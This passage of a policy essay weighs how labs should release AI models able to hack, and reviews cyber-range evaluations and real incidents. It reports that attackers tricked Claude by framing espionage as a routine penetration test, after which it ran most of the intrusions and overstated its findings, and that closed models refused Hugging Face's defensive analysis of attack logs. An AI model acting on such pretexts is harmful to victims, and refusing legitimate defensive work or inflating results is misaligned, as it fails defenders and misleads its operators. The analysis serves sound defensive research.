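The earlier calculation with 100 flaws shows how a head start can help the software maker. When the maker and the attacker each find 50% of the flaws, the attacker can use the 25 that the maker missed. If only the maker has the better tool and the attacker finds just 10%, the attacker can use 100 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 5. Once the attacker gets an equal tool, the number returns to 25, unless the maker has used the time to search more thoroughly. If the maker has found 90% by then, the number stays at 5. This assumes that customers install the fixes.

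Anthropic chose partners by how many people depend on their software. In June it added about 150 organisations, and it estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The pump company would never qualify, but it would still benefit if the maker of its ordering software qualified and its own IT staff installed the resulting patches.

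One objection is that a single company decides whose security comes first and leaves out nearly everyone. In the same June announcement, Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, but it had by then admitted only about 200 organisations. It said wider release required safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. It presented the selection as temporary, and in October it announced that Glasswing's members would move into a larger programme that security professionals can apply to join.

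Some sceptics think Anthropic exaggerated the danger. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, they argue that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, and that GPT-5.5's launch did not cause a catastrophe. This is a fair reason to doubt the most alarming predictions. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic could safely have released Mythos Preview to everyone, because OpenAI puts guardrails on its public models and attackers may need time to build a new model into their frameworks. Benchmarks can also miss the ability that worried Anthropic most. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that Anthropic worried more about Mythos Preview's skill at turning flaws into complete attack chains than about its skill at finding them.

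### Verify users and open access widely

In the same month, OpenAI, by contrast, opened its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to vetted government offices at every level, from federal to local. It had previously limited the programme to a small group of partners. Approved offices get versions of OpenAI's models that block fewer requests. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, told Gold in *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels* that the company did not think it should decide alone who gets its tools. She wanted to help everyone who needs cyber defence, not only the largest companies.

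The best argument for this is that much defensive work can only be done by people with access to the network they are defending. Apple and Microsoft can fix their own products, but they cannot find the web application that Equifax forgot it was running, or the administrator's password that someone left in a file at the pump company. A lab that picks the 200 most important organisations may choose well and still miss most of the places where intruders get in.

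Critics can answer that an identity check does not show what someone will do with the model. Each additional account is also one more that a criminal could steal or an employee could misuse. Reading a user's requests does not establish their intent either, as the example of the security tester showed. In June, Anthropic said that making safeguards both strong and precise enough was a major challenge.

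Supporters of verification can reply that it does not have to be perfect. Because the lab keeps the model on its own computers, it can monitor use and close accounts. A criminal who has given a real name also runs a greater risk of arrest, which Murphy and Stone identified as a deterrent. A later section covers how many attackers such checks stop in practice.

Baker's point about who decides is less convincing. OpenAI still designs the vetting and can refuse an applicant, although she said the company would take some guidance from the White House. Anthropic has moved towards OpenAI's position. Its October programme has three tiers of access, and security teams apply for the one that suits their work. The two companies now disagree mainly about how many people to admit and how soon.

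### Publish the weights

Twenty-five companies and organisations signed an open letter on 24 July 2026 urging American policymakers not to restrict open-weight models prematurely (Nvidia, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, 2026). By 3 August more than 270 had signed, including OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic (Microsoft, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the letter in his first post on X and wrote that open models "strengthen safety and cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026).

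The letter is mostly about competition and American leadership, but it also makes an argument about security. The signatories argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect attacks and rehearse their response. They add that more outsiders can examine an open model for weaknesses, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

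An incident that same month gave them a good example. OpenAI's test agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that commercial closed models refused on security grounds when Hugging Face tried to use them to analyse the attack logs. Hugging Face then turned to open models that it could run itself. Attack logs contain much of the same text as an attack, so a safeguard that looks for dangerous text can easily block the victim. If the victim runs an open model on its own machines, no outside company can refuse the work, and the logs never have to leave those machines.

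The incident is strong evidence that safeguards can obstruct urgent defensive work, but weaker evidence for publishing the most capable hacking models. Existing open models were good enough to read the logs, and a closed model with fewer blocks might also have worked if Hugging Face had passed a lab's checks beforehand.

Tom Uren, who writes a cybersecurity newsletter, wants American open-weight models because he thinks American firms will keep turning to China unless they have a good domestic alternative. *America Needs Homegrown Open-Weight Models* (Uren, 2026) discusses a congressional report on American companies' dependence on Chinese models. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, open-weight models accounted for 60% of American use in August 2026, measured by the amount of text processed, and most of those models were Chinese. Uren's argument weakens the case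 for American restraint, because powerful open models will exist even if American labs publish none, but it does not show that open weights help defenders more than attackers.

Amodei made the main objection in a statement Anthropic published a few days after the letter. He argued that a developer cannot withdraw weights once it has released them, and that it is very difficult to apply guardrails to an open model or monitor its use. He also rejected the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. He gave an example from biology, where a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly while a defence would take years. The nearest equivalent in software is an agent that takes hours to write an exploit for a flaw that customers take months to patch.

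The signatories concede that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argue that closed models are not automatically safe either. People can break into or misuse closed models, which can also fail in ways outsiders cannot see. This is true, but the two are not equally risky. Anthropic could ban the accounts behind the 2025 espionage campaign when it discovered the campaign, but nobody can do the same to a group running a downloaded model on its own computers.

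The two sides partly agree on policy. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wants governments to require safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. Nvidia launched an alliance to promote open models for security and wrote in the announcement that the world needs both open and closed models. They still disagree about whether a developer should publish a model that tests have shown to be very good at hacking.

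These positions match commercial interests. Nvidia gains from every additional model that needs its chips, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models that only they control, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Axios also reports that critics, including Trump administration adviser David Sacks, say extra scrutiny of open models could amount to regulatory capture, meaning safety rules that protect the largest companies from competitors.

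### Leave the skill out, or slow down

All of these policies assume that a capable hacking model exists. If a model cannot write a working exploit, a criminal gains much less from stealing an account, tricking the model into ignoring its rules, or copying its weights.

A lab could try this in several ways. It could filter malware and examples of attacks out of the training data. It could leave offensive tasks out of the later stages of training, when a model improves by attempting problems and receiving a score. Or it could attempt unlearning, which means altering a finished model so that it loses particular knowledge but keeps the rest.

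Anthropic has tried some version of this on models it sells widely. While training Claude Opus 4.7, its first release after Glasswing began, it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" cyber capabilities, ITPro reported. It also avoided training the later Claude Opus 5 directly on offensive cyber tasks, according to SecurityWeek.

Slowing down is a broader remedy. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July 2026, signed by 1,324 employees of leading AI companies. Willison (2026) lists Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence among the signatories. Signing the letter is not in itself a position on models that can hack, but someone who worries about such models has a clear reason to want a slower pace. If hacking skill arrives with general ability, a lab can avoid it only by holding back general ability. Anthropic also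 said in June that the safeguards for a wide release did not yet exist.

The main objection, from Zhuo and colleagues, is that attackers will get these abilities anyway. Attackers can build their own agents or alter open models, so when a lab abstains, it mostly deprives defenders. Zhuo and colleagues would rather labs build strong hacking agents and confine them to cyber ranges that are cut off from the internet and record every action. Developers would then turn what the agents find into patches and tests, and release only agents that detect and repair flaws.

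But a lab can leave the skill out of one product without giving it up everywhere. Anthropic sells Opus 5 to the public and keeps its Mythos models for vetted users, which is close to what Zhuo and colleagues propose. Slowing down is harder to defend against their objection, because a pause by one lab does little if others reach the same ability a few months later. Either several labs have to stop together, or one lab needs a long enough lead to use the time. Unless labs use the pause to make progress on protections, such as better safeguards or patched software, it only delays the danger.

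### Can hacking skill be separated from coding skill?

If a lab can separate programming skill from hacking skill, it can sell everyone an excellent programming assistant that is poor at attacks, and the debate over access applies only to specialised security models. If it can't, making a model better at programming also makes it better at hacking. Labs then have to decide who gets access each time they improve a model, and anyone who publishes the weights of a first-rate coding model also makes its hacking ability public.

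Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview suggests that hacking ability is closely linked to general capability. Carlini and colleagues write that the company did not explicitly train the model to hack, and that its hacking abilities emerged from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. The same improvements made it better at patching flaws. Anthropic also said that the cyber skill of Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, "likely emerges from its general capabilities".

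This is plausible because an exploit is a program, and writing one draws on the same habits as tracking down a bug: reading unfamiliar code, guessing where an assumption fails, and testing and revising the guess. A programmer also has to understand how a flaw makes code fail before fixing it.

Zhuo and colleagues doubt that filtering the training data will work. A filter can remove examples of exploits, but a model that reasons well about code can work out attacks it has never seen. It already has to do this for obscure programs, because nobody has written about attacks on them. An agent with internet access can also look up what the filter removed. Zhuo and colleagues base this argument on how attacks work and did not train a filtered model to test it.

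Some evidence points the other way, because hacking involves several skills and models do not acquire them at the same rate. In one of its tests, Anthropic has models look for flaws in about a thousand open-source projects and grades the results from 1, for a basic crash, to 5, for complete control of the program. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each caused well over 200 crashes at the two lowest grades, but each reached grade 3 only once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached grade 5 on ten fully patched targets. A crash is often enough to show a maintainer where the flaw is, while an attacker who wants to steal data needs something near grade 5. A lab might therefore try to build a model that is good at finding flaws but bad at exploiting them.

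Opus 4.6 could find flaws but rarely exploit them, while Mythos Preview, which followed within months, could do both. When Anthropic gave both models flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts and Mythos Preview produced 181. Anthropic says it did not set out to teach Mythos Preview to write exploits. A model that finds flaws but can't exploit them may be at an earlier stage of the same development.

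The later Claude models are a better test, because Anthropic was trying to separate cyber skill from general ability. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger thezvi judged that Opus 4.7 was ahead of Opus 4.6 in general but similar in cyber skill. SecurityWeek reported that, in Anthropic's own tests, Opus 5 found flaws at nearly the rate of Claude Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, but was considerably worse at turning them into exploits. Opus 5 matched or beat Mythos 5 on many other evaluations, according to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*, so the gap was not due to Opus 5 being weaker overall. The next Mythos model, 5.1, also did substantially better than Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests Anthropic reported.

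Anthropic says it deliberately made Opus 5 weaker at hacking through its training choices. That may be right, but the comparison with the Mythos models does not establish it, because Opus 5 is also cheaper and differs from them in other ways that could explain the gap. Anthropic has also said that Mythos Preview learned to write exploits without explicit training. If so, leaving out such training may not be enough to prevent the skill, although Anthropic may have trained Mythos 5 differently. A more convincing experiment would train the same model twice, with and without offensive material, and compare both versions on hacking and ordinary programming.

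The separation would also have to persist if someone trained the model further. Refusal training teaches a model to decline requests that it could fulfil, and Zhuo and colleagues note that anyone who has the weights can undo it with a little more training. Adding a skill that the model never learned should take more work, but how much more is uncertain. Amodei mentions research by AE Studio and Anthropic on "modular training strategies" as a promising way to make open-weight models safer, but gives no results for hacking.

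This evidence suggests that a lab can probably limit a model's ability to write exploits to some degree, at least for a time, but is unlikely to build a model that programs very well and cannot find flaws. Anthropic does not seem to rely on the training choice alone, since it also blocks requests for exploits and penetration testing in Opus 5. The proposal by Zhuo and colleagues to release defensive agents faces a similar problem, because an agent that understands a flaw well enough to repair it has already done much of an attacker's work. The proposal therefore depends on restricting what the agent may do as well as what it knows.

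### Four quantities

People who agree about the technology can still disagree about release, because the choice depends on four quantities. The first is uplift, meaning how much more the model helps attackers than their next best tool does. The second is the share of those attackers that safeguards stop. The third is how much defensive work the restrictions prevent, since the flaws that excluded defenders would have fixed stay open. The fourth is the number of months until attackers can get an equal model elsewhere, because withholding a model helps only until then.

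Suppose that a lab is choosing between a wide release with safeguards and a programme for selected defenders. In a simple version of the trade-off, it should keep the model restricted when

extra harm per month × (1 − share stopped) × months > losses from the defensive work prevented.

As an invented example, suppose attackers with free use of the model would do an extra $20 million of damage a month, and safeguards would stop 75% of it. A wide release would then cause $5 million of damage a month, or $60 million in total if attackers will have an equal model in 12 months anyway. Suppose also that a restricted programme would keep some defenders from using the model for a one-off clean-up of their systems, which would cost them $40 million in later break-ins. The restricted programme would then be better by $20 million.

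If attackers will have an equal model in 6 months, and nothing else changes, the damage from a wide release falls to $30 million, less than the $40 million that restriction costs. The lab should then release the model widely, even though it is just as dangerous as before and the safeguards are no better.

The real quantities are more complicated than these. The attackers who get past safeguards may be the most skilled, so stopping 75% of attackers could prevent much less than 75% of the damage. The defensive losses may also grow with every month of restriction. If they grew in proportion to the wait, as the damage from release does, the length of the wait would not affect which choice is better. A rival's equally capable model ends the wait only if attackers can use it, and they may not be able to if the rival restricts it too.

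Each side's case depends on different assumptions about the terms in the formula. Anthropic's approach makes most sense if uplift is large, safeguards often fail and the wait is long enough for the selected defenders to do their work. OpenAI's makes more sense if vetting stops most attackers and small organisations have a lot of useful work to do. Publishing the weights reduces the share stopped to nearly zero, so it would cause up to $240 million of damage in the example with a 12-month wait. Its supporters need to believe that attackers already have similar tools or soon will, or that open access prevents far more than $40 million in losses. Leaving the skill out reduces uplift directly, but defenders lose it too.

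If any developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model, that ends the wait for one, and other labs gain nothing more by withholding theirs. Restricting a model too tightly is also easier to correct than publishing its weights by mistake, because a lab can admit more users the following week but cannot take back published weights.

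## What AI agents can do in tests

Uplift depends partly on how much a model can do without an expert's help. Testers measure this by giving an agent a target and leaving it to work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. In April 2024, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In December 2026, AISI reported that in every run they finished, two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated company network built to resist attack.

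The same agents might still fail against a real company, because every test leaves out something a real intruder has to deal with. How much we can learn about the pump company from a result depends on what the testers left out.

### What each kind of test measures

The simplest test is a capture-the-flag puzzle. Testers hide a short piece of text, the flag, in a system with a weakness, and the model has to exploit that weakness to read the flag. A puzzle might involve a badly written login page or a program whose source code the model cannot see. AISI has 95 of these narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

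No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. AISI then tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Digital Watch reported scores of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview's two scores differ by 4.4 points, more than the 2.8 points between the two models, so a gap of a few points is a poor guide to which model hacks better. The tasks also test one skill at a time, and their setup makes clear from the start that there is something to find.

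Exploit-writing benchmarks, such as CyberGym and ExploitGym, are closer to a security researcher's job. The model receives software with a known vulnerability and has to write an exploit for it. Scores depend heavily on what counts as success. In the Anthropic tests described earlier, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 caused more than 200 crashes but never took full control of a program.

In the security company Irregular's FrontierCyber test, the model gets a goal and current, off-the-shelf software or hardware, with no assurance that a flaw exists. Nobody has planted a vulnerability or worked out a route in advance. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which describes tests it ran with OpenAI, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In one challenge, GPT-6 Astra found an unknown memory error in a widely used open-source database and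 wrote an exploit that would let anyone with network access to the server run commands on it. In another, it took over part of a common browser, but only because the testers had switched off the browser's sandbox, which normally confines such an attack. A real attacker would have needed a second exploit to escape the sandbox.

Irregular sorted the challenges by how hard it expected them to be, and neither model solved any in the hardest group, called Elite. Below that level, the labels did not predict the models' results well. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones.

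A cyber range tests whether an agent can combine these skills. The agent has to explore a simulated network, break into one machine, use what it finds there to reach the next, and keep track of all this for hours. AISI also calculates time horizons, which summarise a model's results across many tasks by how long those tasks take people. An 80% time horizon of 16 minutes means the model would succeed four times in five at tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and notes that it applies only to tasks like those in AISI's collection.

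### The Last Ones

AISI's range The Last Ones simulates an attack on a small company. The agent has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database, which takes 32 steps that the testers group into nine milestones. The steps include reconnaissance, exploitation, stealing credentials, moving between machines and working out how unfamiliar programs behave. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours.

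The agent starts with access to the network, so the test begins at roughly the point the gang reaches after breaking into the pump company's ordering site. It works in a simple scaffold with standard hacking tools and can use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. When a run gets too long for the model to hold in memory, the scaffold condenses the earlier part, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026).

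Opus 4.6 completed 16 of the 32 steps on average. In April 2026 Mythos Preview averaged 22 and became the first model to finish all 32, in 3 of 10 attempts. In May AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. The version tested in April had got stuck on the ordinary office computers in Cooling Tower, so its failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

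When an attack has many steps, small differences in reliability at each step greatly change how often an agent finishes. Suppose, as a simplification, that all 32 steps are equally hard and the agent has to get each one right the first time. To finish 3 times in 10, it needs a success rate of about 96.3% at each step, because 0.963^32 is about 0.3. Raising that rate by about two percentage points, to 98.4%, doubles how often it finishes, to 6 times in 10. A weaker model can therefore go from never finishing to finishing often without learning any new technique, by making fewer mistakes or recovering from more of them.

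Ten attempts is also a small sample. A model that finishes 45% of attempts on average would score 3 or lower in about a quarter of such tests and 6 or higher in another quarter, so the difference between 3 and 6 could be luck. Digital Today had earlier reported GPT-5.5's score as 2 of 10. The change from no completions by any model to several by models from two companies is much better evidence of progress than the ranking among those models.

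Scores also depend on how much computing the testers use. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the study that introduced the two ranges, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each tenfold increase in computing added a similar amount of progress, and the researchers saw no levelling off. Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens, so its scores partly reflect the limit the institute set.

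### How fast the tasks are getting longer

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. If a length doubles every d months, it grows in a year by a factor of

2^(12/d).

Time horizons grow by a factor of about 2.8 a year on the slower estimate and 5.9 on the faster one. Starting from 16 minutes, the time horizon would reach about 45 minutes after a year on the slower trend and just over an hour and a half on the faster one.

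Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI estimates that six of the tasks in its collection would take an expert more than eight hours. Mythos Preview solved all six in every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes almost five doublings, or about 23 months on the faster trend and 39 on the slower. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview a little over six months after releasing Sonnet 4.5. The comparison is rough, because the trend follows the best models at each date and Sonnet 4.5 may have been below it, but the gap is wide.

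These results are too limited to give a reliable new doubling time. There are only six tasks, some of their human times are experts' guesses, and the longest takes only 12 hours, so nobody knows how quickly the newest models would start to fail on longer ones. AISI said it was unclear whether the two models marked a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

The institute had also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, one-fortieth of what it allows on its ranges. Without that limit, the models succeeded so often that the institute could not calculate a time horizon. The limit makes models from different years comparable but understates what the recent ones can do.

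The earlier trend seems fairly robust. Leaving out any single model changes the estimated doubling time from 4.7 months to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which is equivalent to growth of 5.3 to 7.6 times a year. Results from METR, a research non-profit that does similar measurements for software engineering, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months. Since finding and exploiting flaws draws on the same skills as programming, this similar result is some evidence that the trend isn't specific to one institute's tasks.

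### Zero Energy

The Last Ones is easier than many real networks because its builders planted weaknesses and left out most of the usual defences. AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, and nobody planted a way in. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route to the goal, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

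The network has three separately managed parts, one each for the company's ordinary business, administration and research. Administrators use a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and each machine runs software that looks for attacks. The agent starts with a connection to the network but no password. It has to recover the hash, or scrambled form, of the password belonging to the research part's main administrator.

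AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, not counting one that an infrastructure fault cut short. Luck is a less likely explanation for these scores than for those on The Last Ones. A model with a true success rate of 70% would succeed 12 times in a row less than 2% of the time.

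| Range | Model | Finished runs that reached the goal | AISI's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | April 2026 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | April 2026 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | May 2026 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | May 2026 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | May 2026 |
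| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | December 2026 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | December 2026 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | December 2026 |

The institute had expected no model released in 2026 to beat Zero Energy. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told The Guardian, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

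How the models got in may matter more than the score. They formed guesses about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that none of AISI's earlier ranges had produced this behaviour. The behaviour is relevant to the old complaint that agents only repeat published techniques, and these runs are the best public evidence so far for Zhuo and colleagues' view that models can devise new attacks.

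GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in tokens, and its fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The $50 cost of the attack on the pump company was invented, but it now looks about right for the computing. If a successful attack gains $50,000, a gang that pays $168 per attempt breaks even when about one attempt in 300 succeeds. The gang would still need to get such a model without its safeguards, which AISI had switched off for the test.

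The range also had a misconfigured router, which AISI's own review had missed. The error let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected machines without first breaking into the outward-facing ones. The models therefore showed that they could take over the network from a foothold inside it, but not that they could gain that foothold. The error alone does not explain their success, though, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed under the test conditions.

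The mistake may even strengthen the result for ordinary companies. Specialists spent five months on a small network, had a government agency check it, and still left open a path they did not know about. The pump company's two IT staff have probably left several. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

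### From a range to a real network

None of these networks had human defenders. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but nobody to read the alerts, isolate a computer or change a password. On The Last Ones, the agent faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, warned that the Zero Energy results do not prove that AI can now reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or show whether a model could get past a capable security team unnoticed, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

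A simple calculation shows how much this omission could matter. Suppose an agent succeeds in 30% of its attempts, as Mythos Preview did in April. If nobody notices the failures, the attacker can keep trying, and five attempts give an 83% chance of getting in at least once. Now suppose each failed attempt has a chance d of alerting a team that then shuts the attacker out for good. If p is the chance that any one attempt succeeds, the chance that the attacker ever gets in is

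p / (p + (1 − p) × d).

With p at 30%, the agent's chance of eventually succeeding is 46% if the team notices half the failed attempts and 32% if it notices nine in ten. A team that notices most failures therefore removes nearly all the benefit of unlimited tries. Noticing failures helps much less against an agent that usually succeeds on its first try, as GPT-6.2 Astra did on Zero Energy. Defenders would have to catch such an agent during the run.

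Established defences might well detect AI agents. Irregular tested evasion, the skill of avoiding detection, separately from other hacking skills. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks and on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but only 52% on evasion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51% on evasion, so the large improvement in breaking in did not extend to hiding. This is the best evidence in the tests that established defences still work, and it fits Google's observation that attackers' current frameworks give up stealth for speed. However, the agents on the cyber ranges had no reason to avoid detection, and they might behave differently if setting off an alarm ended the run.

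Haigh said that attacks like these would be detectable, but that this is useful only if defenders react in time, according to Diario TI. A bank with analysts on duty all night has a good chance of interrupting a 15-hour intrusion. A range with no defenders is a fair model of the pump company in this respect, because an attack that starts there at six in the evening and takes as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run is over by half past nine the next morning, about when somebody might first look at the alerts.

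AI could do some of the monitoring. Balassone and colleagues (2025) studied contests in which AI agents attacked and defended computer services. When the defenders had to keep the services running, the attackers had no statistically significant advantage. The requirement matters because anyone can protect a website by switching it off, but a business that did so would lose orders. The finding is evidence against the assumption that AI must favour attackers. However, the agents were from 2025, and the lack of a significant difference in a small number of contests doesn't show that the two sides are equal.

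Real networks differ from the ranges in other ways, some of which make an attack harder and some easier. Most companies rely on cloud services to check identities and run their security tools, and Zero Energy had none. A real network is larger, so an agent has more to search and more chances to get lost. It also has old machines, forgotten accounts and people who reuse passwords, which a clean simulation lacks. Zero Energy's software had no patches from September 2026 or later, and the testers had turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it did not work well in the simulation. A careful company would have newer patches and leave the feature on, but many companies are less careful.

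Several test conditions limit how well the models perform. According to Help Net Security, AISI thinks better scaffolding, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could all improve the results. An attacker with a valuable target would be willing to spend more than $168 and to step in when the agent gets stuck.

This uncertainty helps explain why descriptions of the same model differ. OpenAI wrote that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, can find and exploit unknown flaws across "many well-protected systems" without step-by-step guidance. Irregular found that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", while AISI calls Zero Energy a hardened network. Systems can be hardened to different degrees, and the kinds of targets also differ. Irregular mostly tested single products, some of which may have no flaw the model is able to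 exploit. A network has many machines and settings, and an attacker may need only one weak connection between them.

On this evidence, the latest models could probably take over some real company networks by themselves once inside, particularly networks where nobody is monitoring for attacks. Haigh similarly thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that they could compromise some British company networks unaided, given the security practices his agency commonly sees. The tests do not show whether the models could do the same to an organisation with a competent security team.

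### A test that would settle more

The most useful next experiment would run the same agent on the same network with and without a security team. The defenders would work normal shifts, amid ordinary user traffic, and would not know when the attack was coming. The agent would start outside the network and get one attempt, losing if the team shut it out. AISI has said the next version of Zero Energy will have stronger isolation and two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. In April it also planned ranges with active monitoring and real-time response.

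Experienced human testers should attack the same network under the same rules. If the agent got in 3 times out of 10, the result would be alarming if human experts succeeded only once in 10 attempts, but reassuring if they succeeded nine times. Testing a third group, people with little training who work with the agent, would measure uplift directly. AISI did not attempt this on Zero Energy.

The two camps would expect different results. If GPT-6.2 Astra fell from 12 successes in 12 to one or two once people were watching, those who trust established defences would be largely right about any organisation that can afford a security team. If it still succeeded half the time, they would have to explain which defence they were relying on. A result in between would leave room for argument, but it would show how much a security team reduces the success rate.

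Even that would be a simulation. AISI has said that it will also track how AI-assisted penetration tests perform on real systems whose owners have agreed to be attacked. A firm that volunteers for such a test probably already takes security seriously. Including firms like the pump company would give a better picture of who is at risk, but somebody else would have to pay for the testing.

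## What attackers have done with AI agents

Cases published since late 2025 show that AI agents have carried out most stages of some real break-ins. It is much less certain how often the agents succeeded, how much people helped them, and whether the attackers would have got in without them. Investigators rarely see the whole of a real intrusion, whereas testers on a cyber range can replay everything an agent did.

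### The GTG-1002 campaign

GTG-1002 is Anthropic's name for the Chinese state-sponsored group behind the 2025 espionage campaign. Human operators chose about 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and spent ten days tracing it, banning accounts as it found them and warning the organisations affected. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins.

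Claude worked on several targets at once. In one database theft, it logged in with stolen credentials, extracted the scrambled passwords, created an account the attackers could use to return, and sorted what it found by its value to an intelligence service. Claude's work took two to six hours, and the human operator spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the findings and approving what to take. Anthropic saw signs that the group later passed its access to other teams for longer-term spying.

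Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work independently. It based this estimate on the pace and volume of requests, which peaked at several operations per second, and on Claude reading far more data than it wrote. Claude would have written a lot of explanation for someone who only wanted advice, so this pattern is good evidence that it was running much of the operation.

The percentage is hard to interpret because Anthropic did not explain what it counted. In the two sequences for which it gave times, people contributed at most a seventh of the combined time (10 minutes out of 70 in one, 20 out of 140 in the other), and about 4 or 5% if we take the middle of each range. Their share of the commands would be close to zero. Their share of the total work would be much larger if it included building the attack framework. Anthropic also wrote that Claude frequently overstated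 its findings and sometimes presented public information as a critical discovery, so the attackers had to check everything it claimed. If people did that checking, it should count towards their share. A more useful measure would be how many times the operation would have stalled without a person, but Anthropic did not report this.

Outsiders cannot check the estimate either. Anthropic's report named no victims and included none of the server addresses or file fingerprints that security companies often publish so that others can look for the same intruder. Some of this is normal, since victims rarely want publicity and a group that relies on common tools leaves few distinctive files. But the account still rests almost entirely on Anthropic's word. Testimony about the case by Logan Graham, a researcher at the company, brought the claim more attention but did not make it easier to verify. According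 to the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, he described the same division of labour, in which a person supplied targets and general direction and Claude did the rest.

Critics had also objected that the tools were ordinary. Anthropic has since more or less agreed, but argues that the danger came from the scaffolding. In its study of banned accounts, it gave GTG-1002's scaffolding the maximum risk score of 100, even though the group's techniques were ordinary. It added that ATT&CK, the standard public catalogue of attackers' techniques, does not yet cover an agent that links the stages of an attack and changes course by itself. This reasonably answers the objection about tools, but the 80 to 90% figure is as uncertain as before.

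A month after Anthropic's report, Axios still considered fully autonomous attacks out of reach, noting that GTG-1002 had to trick Claude by presenting the work as a routine penetration test. The need for a trick is better evidence about Claude's safeguards than about how independently it can work, since a model may still work alone for hours after being tricked.

### A zero-day that AI probably helped find

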